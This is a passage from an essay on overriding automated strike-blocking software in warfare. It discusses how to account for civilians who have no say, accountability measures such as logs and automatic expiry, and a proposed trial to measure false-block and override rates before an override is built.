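The contrast is less sharp when a state fights on its own territory. The patients in the clinic may then be its own citizens, with families who vote and can go to court. Civilians may also gain from a strike, for example if the rockets are falling on a nearby town. Even then, a benefit to the people in the town does not mean that the people in the clinic have consented.

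Armed forces can still borrow logs, stated reasons and automatic expiry, which work regardless of who benefits from the override. The industrial rule that something else must protect people during a bypass is even more important when those people have no say. But these methods only control an override and do not justify it in the way that the patient's interest justifies a doctor's override.

Others can partly represent the civilians who have no voice in the decision. A force could appoint an officer whose only job is to argue for them, and compensating victims would make the state bear part of the cost. Shany and Shereshevsky describe another useful principle, that IHL applies equally to both sides whether or not their cause is just. A government considering an override could therefore ask whether it would accept an enemy commander having the same control while aiming at one of its own hospitals.

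### A trial before fielding

A force could estimate most of the figures in the formula before building an override. It could run the blocking software on records of past targets until it had 1,000 blocks, then have lawyers and analysts decide which were false. At half an hour per block, this review would take 500 hours. Officers who had not seen the answers would then decide which blocks to override, under time pressure and with only the information available at the time.

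Suppose the trial confirmed that 5% of blocks were false and that officers would override 80% of those. With *b* = *h*, the override would do more good than harm only if officers overrode fewer than 4.2% of correct blocks. If they faced 70 correct blocks chosen at random and overrode none, the force could be 95% confident that the true rate in such trials was below that limit. If they overrode even one, the force would need a larger trial.

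The exercise would probably make the override look better than it would in war, because the officers know they are being observed and are not seeing their own soldiers die. Passing would therefore be weak evidence that the override would work in war, but failing would be a strong reason not to build it. The force could still correct the records behind the false blocks that the lawyers and analysts had found, without allowing any unlawful attacks.
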